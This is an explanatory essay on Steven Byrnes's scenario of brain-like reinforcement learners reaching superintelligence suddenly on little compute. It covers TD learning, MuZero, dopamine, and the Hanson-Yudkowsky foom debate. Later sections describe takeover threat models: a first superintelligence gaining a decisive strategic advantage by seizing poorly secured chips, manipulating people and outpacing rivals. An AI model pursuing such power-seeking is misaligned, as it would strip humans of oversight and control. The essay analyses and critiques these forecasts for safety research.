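# Brain-like reinforcement learners and the prospect of sudden, low-compute general AI

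## What a brain-like reinforcement learner is

A brain-like reinforcement learner is a hypothetical form of artificial intelligence that would learn by the same algorithmic principles as the human brain. Nobody has built one. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Steven Byrnes, a physicist who moved into AI safety research, describes what he expects to happen if somebody does. In his scenario, large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, fall short of human generality however much computing power companies use. Meanwhile, researchers who work with toy models and publish for a small readership discover the main principles of the learning algorithm in the human cortex. Their programs look unimpressive until late in development. Byrnes guesses that once the approach does anything striking, a system that outthinks people at nearly everything will take zero to thirty more person-years of work,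 and that the whole process, starting from obscurity, will take at most two years and perhaps almost no time. He expects hardware to cause little delay, because he estimates that a program with human ability and speed would need about one consumer gaming graphics card for both training and running.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can figure out and carry out new, open-ended projects as people can. Some definitions require much less. Byrnes's test case is a system that writes a business plan, founds the company and grows it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue without human intervention. He cares more about a system's ability to figure things out than about how much it already knows, so a system that had never encountered cryptocurrency would count if it could study it and become an expert. Superintelligence (ASI) is AI that figures things out much better and faster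 than people in essentially all fields. Takeoff is the transition from AI of little general importance to superintelligence. It is sudden if it takes between a few weeks and about two years, and gradual if it takes longer and is visible at each stage.

A FLOP, short for floating-point operation, is one arithmetic step on a computer, such as an addition or a multiplication. A system's training compute is the total number of FLOP its developers use to train it. Computing speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s), so a chip that runs at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for a full day performs about 8.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

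### How language models learn

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers called parameters. In the first stage of training, pretraining, developers feed the network text, and at each position it assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. The training program then adjusts the parameters to make the actual next one slightly more probable. It does this by reducing a penalty, usually the negative logarithm of that probability. If the text is "the capital of France is Paris" and the network gave "Paris" a probability of 0.2, the penalty is about 1.6; at a probability of 0.9, it would be about 0.1. After training on enough text, the network can continue almost any passage plausibly. To generate text, developers sample a word or fragment from its predicted probabilities, add it to the text, and repeat.

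Reinforcement learning comes afterwards. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the model's answers, and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. In a variant, another AI model does the judging. A newer method, reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, uses tasks that a program can check, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer or code that must pass tests. When the result is correct, training makes everything the model wrote to reach it more likely.

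Byrnes calls the first stage imitative learning, and in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) he treats it as the main difference between LLMs and brains. During pretraining, an observation (the next letter in this text is "a") directly becomes a behaviour (output "a" in this context). Human brains can't make this direct conversion, because hearing a sentence trains predictions of coming sounds, while speaking one takes motor commands to the mouth, and no simple rule translates between the two. People do copy each other, but on Byrnes's account they do it because they want to, consciously or otherwise. Someone who sees an admired friend take up skateboarding may try it too, and is less likely to if the skateboarder is an enemy. A brain-like learner could still read the entire internet to improve its predictions of what people write and do, and it could use those predictions in its plans, but reading a text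 would not directly train it to produce that text.

Byrnes attributes 99 per cent of what LLMs can do to imitation. In his partly invented example, a model's chance of writing a hard mathematical proof correctly is 10⁻⁵⁰ with random parameters, 0.1 per cent after pretraining (the imitation stage), 1 per cent after reinforcement learning from human or AI feedback, and 30 per cent after reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. Pretraining accounts for about 156 of the 164 doublings in that chance, or 95 per cent. But the last stage accounts for nearly all the correct proofs, since without it the model fails 99 times in 100. The share credited to imitation therefore depends heavily on how one counts, and on a starting probability that nobody has measured. Byrnes also allows that his claim may stop holding if developers scale up reinforcement learning far enough. It fits the models he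 was writing about in 2025 better than it fits LLMs as a class.

### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning (RL) means learning which actions to take from a numerical reward signal. LLM developers apply it to a network that can already produce a correct proof occasionally. RL from scratch starts without that ability. A program that emits random letters, with a 10⁻⁵⁰ chance of producing the proof, would in practice never receive its first reward. Learners that start from scratch need rewards they can reach early, or an opponent as unskilled as they are, and they need to learn as much as possible from each experience.

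The variety that matters for Byrnes's scenario is actor-critic model-based RL. It has a part that proposes actions (the actor), a part that estimates how well things will go (the critic) and a learned predictor of consequences (the world model). Take a household robot whose programmers reward it for each cup it puts away. One round goes like this:

1. The world model takes in the latest camera image and updates its internal summary: a cup on the table, a closed cupboard.
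2. The actor proposes a plan: pick up the cup and carry it to the cupboard.
3. The world model predicts the result: the robot stands at a closed door with its only gripper full.
4. The critic puts a number on the reward to expect from there onwards. The number is low, so the actor proposes another plan, to open the door first, and the critic rates its predicted outcome higher.
5. The robot carries out the better plan. The world returns a new image, and the reward function, the rule that assigns reward, returns a number.
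6. The training program updates all three parts. The world model moves towards what really happened, the critic corrects its estimate, and the actor becomes more likely to propose plans that turned out better than expected.

A model-free agent acts on habits that past rewards have built up, without looking ahead. Byrnes's hypothetical learner would also keep learning for as long as it ran, by repeating the update in step 6, whereas developers usually fix an LLM's parameters before release.

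The critic's correction has a standard form. Write V(s) for the estimated future reward from situation s, r for the reward on the next step, s′ for the situation after that step, and γ (gamma) for a discount factor, usually a little under 1, which makes distant reward count for less. The temporal-difference error is

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

It compares the old estimate with one made a step later, which is slightly better informed because it includes one actual reward. The critic then shifts V(s) by αδ, where α is the learning rate.

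In a maze with two steps, the agent walks from square A to square B for no reward, then from B to the exit for a reward of 1. Suppose γ is 0.9, α is 0.5, and all values start at 0. On the first pass, V(A) stays at 0 because the reward for leaving A is 0 and V(B) is still 0. The error at B is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, so V(B) rises to 0.5. On the second pass, the error at A is 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45, which raises V(A) to 0.225. The error at B is 1 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.5, so V(B) rises to 0.75.

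| | V(A) | V(B) |
|---|---|---|
| After pass 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| After pass 2 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| After pass 3 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| After pass 10 | 0.890 | 0.999 |
| Agent with a map, after one visit | 0.9 | 1 |

The last row shows an agent that stored a map of what it saw on its single visit: A leads to B, B leads to the exit, and the exit gives a reward of 1. It can compute V(B) = 1 and V(A) = 0.9 × 1 without taking another step. Even with the highest learning rate, α = 1, the other agent would still value A at 0 after the first pass, because B's value was 0 when the agent left A. The reward's effect spreads back only one square per pass, so in a corridor of a hundred squares the first would keep the value 0 through 99 passes. Crediting several steps at once partly solves this problem, while storing a map removes it.

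This is why people who hope for learning from few experiences put so much weight on world models. An agent with a model can calculate what it would otherwise have to learn by repeating an experience. A two-step maze makes this look easier than it is in realistic settings, because the maze never changes and the agent can learn all of it in one visit. In a kitchen or a stock market, learning the model is the hard part, and an agent that plans with a wrong model computes wrong values.

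### MuZero, a working example

The MuZero family of game players, from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, is probably the closest thing to this scheme that engineers have built and fully documented. Its predecessor, AlphaZero, reached superhuman play in chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) with the rules of each game built in, so it could look ahead by simulating legal moves exactly. MuZero, introduced in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019), has no built-in simulator and has to learn a substitute.

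The program uses three neural networks that are trained together. The representation network turns the program's observations, such as a board position or the recent screens of a video game, into a list of numbers called the hidden state. The dynamics network is the world model. It takes a hidden state and a candidate action, and predicts the reward and the next hidden state. The prediction network takes any hidden state and outputs a probability for each move (the actor) and an estimate of future reward (the critic).

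Before each move, MuZero runs a tree search consisting of 800 simulations in board games or 50 in Atari video games. Each simulation starts from the current hidden state and follows a path of imagined moves, chosen using the predicted probabilities, values and rewards. When the path reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the dynamics network computes the new hidden state and the prediction network evaluates it. MuZero then uses this evaluation to update the estimates along the path. The search visits promising moves more often, and MuZero chooses its real move with a probability proportional to the number of visits.

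For training, the program draws a stretch of an earlier game from storage, feeds the actions that were really played through the dynamics network for five steps, and compares the predictions with what followed. Predicted rewards should match the observed rewards. Predicted move probabilities should match the visit shares from the search, so the actor gradually comes to propose at once what the search needed hundreds of simulations to find. For the value estimate in board games the target is the final result, −1, 0 or +1. In Atari, where play is long and points arrive along the way, it is

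z = u₁ + γu₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹uₙ + γⁿν

where the u's are the next n observed rewards and ν is the search's own estimate of the value at the end of them. With n = 1, target minus prediction is u₁ + γν − V(s): the temporal-difference error again, with the search's estimate standing in for the critic's.

MuZero plans without being given the rules of the game, and its training doesn't reward it for representing the board accurately. Its hidden state only has to yield good predictions of reward, value and move, even if no one could reconstruct the position from it. This simplification helps in games, but it also makes MuZero less like brains, which on Byrnes's account learn a great deal by predicting sights and sounds, whether or not any reward depends on them.

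Schrittwieser and colleagues tested what search and the learned model contribute by training the same kind of network as MuZero's on the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, with a model-free objective and no search. This network learned much more slowly than MuZero and levelled off at a far lower score. They conjecture that search provides a stronger learning signal than raw experience does, which is what the maze example illustrates on a smaller scale. However, the experiment covered only one game, and even the version of MuZero they tuned to need less data used 200 million frames of play per Atari game.

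The programmers also gave MuZero a score computed by the game, a short list of possible actions, and as many restarts as training required, none of which is available in ordinary life. The 2019 version predicts a single outcome for each action, with no allowance for chance, and Schrittwieser and colleagues note that their method does not directly address games with hidden information, such as poker. Byrnes writes in *Foom & Doom 2* that, for safety purposes, brain-like AGI would have more in common with MuZero than with LLMs, though it would not be exactly like either.

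### The same parts in the brain

In his series *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022, with revisions into 2026), Byrnes argues that the human brain runs a variant of model-based RL that nobody has yet worked out. He sorts brain regions by whether they learn from scratch. *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* defines such a region as one whose output at first helps the animal no more often than chance would, and becomes useful only through learning within the animal's lifetime. He includes the cortex, the hippocampus, the cerebellum and the striatum, a group of structures deep beneath the cortex. Together they make up more than 90 per cent of the human brain by volume, and he calls them the Learning Subsystem. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and the brainstem, is the Steering Subsystem. Genes wire most of it directly, and it works from birth.

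Genes would still fix the learning rules, the large-scale wiring and settings such as how fast each region learns, much as an engineer fixes the design of a network before training it, so Byrnes does not use "from scratch" to mean "blank slate". He also distinguishes this kind of learning from the brain's general capacity to change. For example, winning fights strengthens a connection in a rodent's hypothalamus, which makes the animal more aggressive. That connection acts as a counter with perhaps a single adjustable number, and nobody would expect a larger version to do anything cleverer.

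A mouse's escape reflex shows why Byrnes keeps the two subsystems apart. A dark shape expanding overhead often means a bird of prey, and a circuit in the mouse's brainstem detects such shapes and makes the mouse flee. In *Two subsystems*, the next instalment of the series, he argues that evolution could not have run this reflex through the visual cortex. If the cortex learns from scratch, the genome cannot specify in advance which cortical neurons will come to represent an expanding dark shape, so it cannot wire those neurons to the legs. The brainstem therefore needs its own, cruder vision. The same obstacle affects reward, because innate circuits can register sweetness, warmth or pain but have no direct access to learned concepts such as debt or popularity.

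In Byrnes's account of the brain as an actor-critic model-based RL system, the cortex is both actor and world model, the striatum contains the critic, and the hypothalamus and brainstem supply the reward function. His example is a person who feels cold downstairs and thinks of the sweater upstairs. The cortex produces that thought, which is also a plan, and the striatum estimates that the plan is good. While the person climbs the stairs, the Steering Subsystem has no evidence for or against the plan, so it relies on the striatum's estimate, which keeps the person climbing. Once the sweater is on, innate circuits detect warmth and produce their own evaluation. Dopamine neurons then carry a training signal to the striatum that improves its next estimate. If the striatum had rated the plan poorly at the start, the cortex would have dropped it and produced another.

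This answers the problem of the hundred-square corridor. The idea "I am getting my sweater" stays active in the cortex throughout the trip upstairs, so the striatum can attach value to the idea itself after a single trip, and the reward does not have to be passed back second by second. Byrnes also departs from standard RL, in which the critic estimates the discounted sum of all future rewards. He thinks the brain's critic comes closer to predicting the next innate verdict, whenever it arrives, and he points out that a stubbed toe that hurts for forty seconds does not seem twice as bad to people as one that hurts for twenty.

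The role of dopamine is the best established part of this map, and it was identified decades before Byrnes's work. Wolfram Schultz's group recorded from dopamine neurons in monkeys that received a treat after a visual cue. According to The Transmitter's *What is intelligence*, once the monkeys had learned the connection, the burst of dopamine came with the cue instead of the treat. If the treat then didn't arrive, the neurons fired below their usual rate. Peter Dayan and Read Montague recognised the temporal-difference error in these results. The maze gives the same pattern. Once V(B) has reached 1, the expected reward produces δ = 1 − 1 = 0, and its absence produces δ = 0 − 1 = −1.

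The match is good for brief bursts of dopamine activity and less good beyond them. Early models mostly covered rewards within one short, rather artificial trial and treated the slow background activity of dopamine neurons as constant. *Long-term reward prediction in TD models of the dopamine system* explains that this made it hard to account for neurochemical experiments. Byrnes thinks a single reward system with a single dopamine signal is too simple. He proposes many predictors, most of them small, for such things as stress hormones, goosebumps and freezing in fear, each with its own training signal. He offers some anatomical evidence but concedes that it is not very solid.

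Neuroscientists agree that the hypothalamus and brainstem regulate hunger, temperature, pain responses and many reflexes. Byrnes goes beyond this consensus in claiming that every human desire, including the wish for justice, goes back directly or indirectly to reward signals from those regions. The loops that textbooks describe, from the cortex through the striatum and back, are consistent with his division of labour but do not prove it. His view that the entire cortex, striatum and cerebellum learn from scratch is, as he says, a hypothesis. Evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker, who believe that evolution built specialised modules into the cortex, would reject it. Researchers also dispute whether the cortex runs one simple algorithm throughout.

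Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* praises Byrnes's division of the brain as a remarkable synthesis of the literature. Its author had proposed a similar view in 2016, that evolution equipped the brain with many specific cost functions (numerical measures of error that training reduces) to train different parts of the cortex. The praise therefore shows that Byrnes's picture makes sense to a specialist in comparing brains with learning machines, but it is not an independent test.

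### What “brain-like” leaves out

*Foom & Doom 2* distinguishes a brain-like learner from several things it could be confused with. The learner would begin with random parameters and no knowledge, unlike a whole brain emulation, which would copy a particular brain from a scan and simulate it with its memories and habits in place. Byrnes is interested in the principles of learning and planning, and he expects ordinary chips to run them. He does not mean spiking neural networks, which imitate the short electrical pulses of real neurons and for which some engineers design special chips. In his scenario, people write the learning algorithm, as they write machine-learning code now, and the system acquires its knowledge within a single run. This differs from evolutionary search, in which a computer breeds programs over many generations by variation and selection.

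The most consequential exclusion is motives. Byrnes argues that the human cortex and the squirrel cortex run broadly similar learning algorithms, and that they end up with different skills largely because different innate circuits steer them. For example, the human brainstem might reward high social status, while the squirrel's might reward burying nuts. An engineer who had reproduced the learning algorithm would therefore still need to supply a reward function.

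In *Two subsystems*, Byrnes describes three kinds of drives that a brain-like AGI could have. Some are probably necessary for general intelligence. His main candidate is curiosity, at least early in training, perhaps with an innate pull towards human speech and activity, since a purely curious system might study the patterns in clouds for ever. The social instincts behind love, guilt and fairness do not seem necessary, because high-functioning sociopaths understand the world and other people well while apparently lacking some of those instincts. A brain-like AGI would therefore lack them unless researchers worked out how they operate and persuaded developers to include them. The third kind consists of drives that no animal has ever had, such as one to increase a company's bank balance or to invent a better solar cell. Byrnes expects developers to use drives of this kind by default. His list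 of possibilities includes a drive to do whatever the human supervisor wants, but he notes that no one knows how to implement it.

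## The case for a sudden arrival on little computing power

### The 2008 debate

The idea that a small team might build a superintelligence before anyone else noticed is older than language models. In late 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, and Robin Hanson, an economist, argued about it in a long series of blog posts, which Yudkowsky's institute later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Yudkowsky expected some AI's abilities to jump within weeks or hours, inside one project, while the rest of the world economy carried on as before. He called this jump "foom". Most people who disagreed with him objected to the speed, but Hanson objected mainly to the claim that it would happen inside one project.

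Yudkowsky argued that an AI could improve quickly through feedback, because it could use its inventions to improve itself. Natural selection built human brains, brains worked out the scientific method, and science produced bridges and computers, but none of these products rewired the brain. If an AI's programmers asked it to invent a better algorithm for storing its memories, it could install that algorithm in itself and take on the next problem with a better memory.

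He compared this to reinvesting interest. A bond that pays $10 a year has paid $30 after three years if the owner spends the money, but if the owner buys more bonds with it, the total grows exponentially. In symbols, a quantity that depends only on time, y = f(t), gives way to one whose growth depends on its own size:

dy/dt = f(y)

Yudkowsky did not think anyone could solve such an equation to describe a real AI. He concluded more loosely that this kind of feedback tends either to die out or to explode, and compared it to a nuclear chain reaction. If each neutron leads to 0.9994 new ones, a population of neutrons shrinks to about 0.25 per cent of its original size over 10,000 generations. At 1.0006 it grows about 400-fold. The feedback dies out when a compiler (a program that translates other programs into machine code) optimises itself, because it gets faster once, by perhaps 50 per cent,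 and then has nothing left to improve. An AI would improve itself at a pace people could follow only if the returns diminished at just the right rate, which Yudkowsky thought very unlikely.

Hanson disagreed. He estimated that an AI which went from unimportance to world domination would have to double its capability about sixty times, and he saw no precedent for that within a week. In real economies, dozens of factors speed each other up, and the result is usually steady exponential growth. He also doubted that a few insights could give one project that much growth. His example was Douglas Engelbart, whose team built the first computer mouse and early hypertext in the 1960s, aiming to use better tools to make better tools. Engelbart understood the key ideas long before others did, but his team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson argued that most tools also need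 thousands of small insights, which accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky replied that he expected some years of ordinary work before the critical point, and that his argument would hold equally well if the foom took two years instead of a week. Hanson pointed out that if the AI became visible after one year, the world would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secure for two years might be difficult, but that people had done such things before.

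The phrase "a brain in a box in a basement" entered the dispute in June 2011, when Yudkowsky and Hanson debated in person at the trading firm Jane Street. Yudkowsky said he had taken it from someone else. He pictured a team much like the would-be AI projects of the day reaching some deep new insights, combining them with published ones, and working in its basement until it had an AI able to reprogram itself. From the start, he assumed this would take little hardware, because he thought a well-designed mind would need less data and fewer computing operations than a human one. Hanson compared the scenario to Captain Nemo inventing a whole submarine technology with a handful of companions. He gave it a small probability, but one high enough that he thought somebody should work on it.

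In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom put the question of speed into a formula:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 6* explains optimisation power as the effort that people or the system itself put into making the system smarter. Recalcitrance is how hard it is to make the system smarter. Bostrom never defined intelligence in a way that would let anyone put numbers into the formula, so the formula is useful for sorting arguments but cannot produce forecasts. He called a takeoff fast if it took minutes to days, moderate if it took months or years, and slow if it took decades or centuries, so Byrnes's two years would count as moderate.

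### A simple core that language models lack

Yudkowsky's picture went out of fashion as LLMs improved in public, at great expense, inside large companies. Byrnes guesses that over 95 per cent of the people working on AI alignment, safety and governance now expect LLMs to lead to superintelligence along a smooth path. In *Foom & Doom 1* he defends something close to the older picture, with the modest aim of showing that it hangs together. His reasoning has four main premises:

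1. General intelligence has a fairly simple core, a learning algorithm that nobody has yet discovered.
2. LLMs do not have this core and will not acquire it.
3. A system that cannot get its abilities by imitation needs most of its development before it is useful at all.
4. Once it is useful, little further work separates it from superintelligence.

Byrnes's evidence for the simple core is the human brain. The instructions for building it have to fit into a rather small genome. The cortex consists of about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers, and he thinks it runs more or less one learning algorithm throughout. Evolution changed little between our common ancestor with chimpanzees and modern humans, yet humans went on to invent farming, science and rockets without further changes to the brain's design. Nobody knows how the cortex works. Dozens of theories about its layers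 contradict each other, and the simulations built on them are rudimentary. Byrnes infers that at least one very powerful learning algorithm remains to be found, since a correct and complete theory would let programmers build something that does what the cortex does.

Byrnes thinks an AI with this core will be able to learn a new line of work, such as industrial design, without anyone adapting it to the task. Many economists expect people to do the research and development for that adaptation, while researchers who expect LLMs to become AGI say other AIs will do it. Humans already learn without such adaptation. Eight billion people share essentially one brain design, and one who wants to become an industrial designer goes and learns. Someone who takes the controls of an unfamiliar remote-operated robot improves within hours, without engineers having to build a robot-piloting version of the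 human brain. If AI works this way too, much of the labour that other forecasters think is needed to reach superintelligence would be unnecessary.

Byrnes offers no comparable defence of his premise that LLMs will never reach superintelligence, whatever data, reinforcement learning or surrounding software developers add. He says he will not argue for it in the essay. He grants that he could be wrong and doesn't want to discourage others from planning for that case. He also expects it to become clear quite soon whether he is right.

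### Most of the work comes before anyone notices

Even if Byrnes is right about the core and about LLMs, the new kind of AI might not arrive suddenly. It could pass through years of mediocre but useful versions, as LLMs did. Byrnes replies that imitative learning gives an LLM human-like performance early but then leaves it limited by what people already know, whereas a brain-like learner gets no such early boost. A child who doesn't understand a remark says "huh?" instead of repeating it in the same context from then on. Children also don't need a finished language to copy. In Nicaragua, deaf children who had not grown up with a grammatical language created a new sign language among themselves, whereas an LLM trained without any grammatical text would not start producing grammar.

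Byrnes compares such a learner to AlphaZero, MuZero's predecessor, which also learned from scratch. It took a lot of work to get AlphaZero to the level of a skilled human, and then very little more to make it far better than any human. Byrnes expects that a learner that can reach human-level understanding without copying it can likewise keep improving with more training and trivial amounts of further research. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who expects a more gradual takeoff, disputes what the record in Go implies. The analogy is also weak because AlphaZero improved during the training of a finished algorithm, while Byrnes's argument depends on how progress goes during the research needed to finish one. A partly correct version of AlphaZero might have stalled at any level, including a useful one.

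The threshold that matters to him is when the new approach does something impressive, whether that is helping with AI research, opening a large new market, or simply seeming intelligent to observers. Before that, he imagines it being like probabilistic programming, a method of building statistical models as computer programs, which wins on a few benchmarks and has some niche applications and enthusiastic supporters, but otherwise attracts little attention. LLMs make the threshold harder to reach, because a newcomer will earn little money or attention until it does something that they can't.

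His estimate of zero to thirty person-years therefore depends partly on how good LLMs are. The better they get, the later a brain-like learner will stand out beside them, and the less work will then remain to reach superintelligence. Somebody could accept the low figure and still believe that the algorithm will improve slowly for decades, mostly at levels of ability that nobody outside the field cares about. In that case, the takeoff would be sudden for the public and for governments, but not for a specialist who had been following the toy models.

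Byrnes gives further reasons why little work would remain. He argues that the human brain leaves "plenty of room at the top". Programmers could give a brain-like system more neurons, run it faster, and add more of whatever separates geniuses from everyone else. They could also make it curious and interested in getting things done, whereas people spend much of their effort on status and gossip. Copies of the system could share what they had learned by merging changes to their parameters, and could communicate much faster than speech allows. He imagines the result as a million sped-up, telepathic, enlarged copies of the mathematician John von Neumann. In his scenario, they would spend a day on an unfamiliar subject, which at their speed would amount to months or years of thinking, and would then outperform the best human experts.

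The other reason is what Byrnes calls a neuroscience overhang, a stock of unused knowledge in the roughly 100,000 papers neuroscientists have published on how the brain works in detail. He claims that once researchers understand in outline how the brain figures things out, they will quickly be able to interpret this literature and copy the brain's smaller tricks whenever they get stuck. In 2008 Yudkowsky had described the general pattern as a bucket of resources behind a locked door. A correct theory would plausibly make old results easier to interpret, as theories often do, but Byrnes asserts, and does not show, that these results contain what a programmer needs.

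An obvious objection, which Byrnes associates with Paul Christiano, a leading proponent of gradual takeoff, is that developers could use speed, scale and copying earlier to make up for a mediocre algorithm. AI would then become useful well before it matched the brain's design. Byrnes replies that a gradual takeoff requires a bottleneck that allows impressive results but prevents superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of experiments, and he can't think what it would be. In a footnote he considers whether the bottleneck could be ten thousand small things, but sets this aside by appealing to the simple core. That possibility is Hanson's old objection about Engelbart. Anyone who shares Hanson's view that working technology needs thousands of small insights already has a bottleneck in mind, so Byrnes's reply will persuade only readers who have accepted the simple core.

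The history of LLMs seems to favour Hanson here, since on a common account a long series of algorithmic improvements has added up to a gain of many orders of magnitude. In a note added to the essay in July 2026, Byrnes calls this account somewhat misleading. Where it is true, he attributes the improvements to features specific to LLMs, particularly their dependence on large amounts of data and computing power, so he would not expect the same long series in a brain-like learner.

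### The figures

| Quantity | Byrnes's estimate |
|---|---|
| Research from first impressive result to superintelligence | 0 to 30 person-years |
| Calendar time from apparent irrelevance to superintelligence | 0 to 2 years |
| One training run, from random parameters to adult human level | a couple of weeks |
| Arrival, counted from June 2025 | probably 5 to 25 years |

He presents all of these as guesses, several of them with an "I dunno". The lower limit of zero would apply if a single training run passed both thresholds, perhaps in the same week.

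People take about two decades to grow up, but Byrnes assumes that a machine would learn more than a hundred times as fast, because chips are quicker, many copies can gather experience in parallel, and developers would leave out much of what childhood contains. He expects researchers to use about ten data-centre chips, although he thinks one gaming card would be enough if they were willing to wait many months. A hundredfold speed-up would shorten twenty years to about ten weeks. To finish in two weeks, the learner would have to be about 520 times as fast as a person. The length of a run matters because researchers learn from each one before starting the next. In two years they could complete about fifty successive runs of two weeks, but only about ten if each took ten weeks.

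Byrnes gives a range of 2030 to 2050 for arrival, though very little else in the scenario depends on the date. He answers people who think 2030 is absurdly early by noting that the field went from no LLMs in 2018 to GPT-4 in 2023, even though it had to build huge data centres and train many specialists along the way, which the new approach would not require. His reply to people who think 2050 is absurdly late is that important ideas sometimes take a long time to find. He doubts, based on the state of current research, that anyone will get there in under five years, but he rules nothing out.

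### Sudden without self-improvement

Byrnes uses Bostrom's formula to explain why he needs no feedback loop. If effort stays constant, the time to cross a gap is the total work divided by the effort:

time = work / researchers

Fifteen researchers would get through thirty person-years of work in two years. The forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which LLMs become superintelligent, expect the same gap to take millions of person-years. For a single million, the same fifteen researchers would need about 67,000 years, and finishing in two years would take the equivalent of half a million researchers. The *AI 2027* forecasters also predict a takeoff within months, so they need AIs to supply the missing labour. In Bostrom's terms, they expect high and rising recalcitrance, with optimisation power rising even more steeply, while Byrnes expects recalcitrance to be low. (Real projects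 divide less neatly than this, and thirty people can't always do in one year what one person does in thirty.)

Bostrom's argument for a fast takeoff seems to have been closer to that of the *AI 2027* forecasters. A participant in the discussion of *Superintelligence 6* found few good reasons in Bostrom's book to expect low recalcitrance (that is, that intelligence would be easy to improve), and concluded that the argument had to rest on an enormous increase in effort. If the brain really has a simple core, Byrnes supplies a reason to expect low recalcitrance.

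Byrnes also disagrees here with Yudkowsky, who thought human brains and institutions so inefficient that an AI would soon outdo them at AI research. In Yudkowsky's 2008 account, self-improvement could take over before the AI was even slightly superhuman. Byrnes replies that an AI will become good at AI research through the same general competence that makes it good at everything else. By the time it can redesign itself, he argues, the disputed part of the transition will be over. He expects self-improvement to happen if people allow it, and to shorten the end of an already short transition.

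### No deployment, and one decisive winner

Byrnes's central guess is that nobody will put brain-like AI to practical use before it becomes superintelligent. Until two years before that point, or much less, it would be worse than LLMs at any intellectual work, so customers would have no reason to want it. The research would be cheap enough that developers would not need revenue to pay for chips. Any engineer who might prepare the current version for sale could instead improve the next one, with many obvious improvements to try. Some developers might also hold it back out of concern for safety or for the system's welfare. Byrnes doubts that developers would make much use of it even in their own work before then. He makes an exception for robotics, where an early version might earn some money.

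These reasons apply most strongly to a small group with one goal. A large company has engineers for both jobs and investors who like products. Such a company could still find the algorithm first in this scenario.

The first superintelligence would then appear in a world much like the present one. Byrnes expects it to have what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, meaning it could crush or co-opt all competition if it chose to. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* reconstructs Bostrom's argument with a central premise that some superintelligent agent will probably gain so much power that nobody on Earth could stop it.

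Byrnes builds his case on an idea he calls free energy, which he takes from Yudkowsky by way of Christiano. It means unused opportunities to gain power, such as poorly secured chips, profitable businesses that nobody has founded, and people whom a skilled manipulator could win over. A superintelligence may find many such opportunities in a world where a mediocre AI has nothing left to exploit. Christiano hopes that well-behaved AIs will gradually use up the opportunities before a dangerous AI can. Byrnes thinks there would be no time, and that even if AIs of middling ability spread around the world for five years first, the superintelligence that followed could outbid or overpower them. Whether he divides development into three stages or five, he maintains that at least one stage would still be large enough to overwhelm everything before it.

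Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, paraphrases the usual objection that sudden jumps in technology are very rare, that one project can hardly produce more innovations than the rest of the world combined, and that slightly weaker rivals would form a coalition against the leader. He argues that a project could gain a decisive advantage even if takeoff were gradual. If he is right, Byrnes could be right about the winner even if takeoff is slower than he expects.

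The scenario also has some internal tension. Byrnes expects that once the method is known, tens of thousands of groups will be able to train a superintelligence. If training takes two weeks, a rival who learns the method is two weeks behind. The first system then wins decisively only if its makers keep the method secret or if it moves within days. Byrnes relies on something like the latter, since an AI that seizes chips can use them to seize more. That is possible, but it requires much more than a clever learning algorithm. Yudkowsky has become less definite about a single winner. According to *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a defence of his 2025 book with Nate Soares, he still leans towards one dominant AI, but the book's online supplement treats the question as a hard call.

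### “Someone would have found it already”

If a simple and far better way to build AI exists and would run on cheap hardware, it is strange that an industry spending billions has missed it. Byrnes concedes that technologies with extreme profit potential rarely make sudden leaps that were possible many years earlier. He lists as exceptions the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025, wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions.

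The torpedo bat and the wheeled suitcase show that a large market can overlook a simple idea for a long time. The bat puts more of the wood where batters tend to hit the ball, and any bat maker could have tried it generations ago. But few people were searching for either idea, and neither needed a scientific discovery. Nuclear chain reactions are closer to what Byrnes has in mind, because nobody could build one until physicists understood fission. Fission was discovered in 1938, and the first self-sustaining reaction followed four years later. That supports his picture of a long wait for understanding followed by rapid progress. It gives less support to the idea that a small group could succeed with few resources, since going from a reaction to a bomb took one of the largest industrial projects of the war.

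His other examples come from mathematics and statistics. The Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, was still unsolved when Byrnes wrote, despite the promise of a million-dollar prize and lasting fame. Statisticians were confused about cause and effect for decades before Judea Pearl and others produced a simple framework for it. The Pearl example is stronger because the solution exists and people can see that it is elegant. The Riemann Hypothesis shows only that reward and talent don't guarantee success, not whether a proof would be short.

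A list of exceptions can refute the claim that markets never miss such things, but it can't show how likely an undiscovered core is, and Byrnes doesn't claim that it does. He considers the cortex his best answer. It is a different kind of evidence because its algorithm, though undiscovered, demonstrably works. But the cortex doesn't show that the algorithm would be short when written down, or that a small group could complete it. Decades of failed attempts suggest that the problem is hard. To keep his estimate of thirty person-years, Byrnes has to assume that nearly all of that difficulty comes before the first impressive result.

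### What survives if a premise fails

Byrnes argues for the simple core and for the claim that usefulness comes late. He declines to defend two other claims in the essay, that LLMs will fall short and that one gaming graphics card is enough. For the second, he refers readers to a separate post. The scenario's conclusions rest on different premises, so rejecting one premise would not refute all of them.

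The scenario would no longer apply if LLMs reached superintelligence first. AIs might still discover brain-like algorithms, but the world would already have changed beyond recognition. Byrnes has considered a milder version, in which LLMs that are not superintelligent invent the new approach. He doubts that this will happen and says he isn't sure he would care, since his concern is with what follows the invention.

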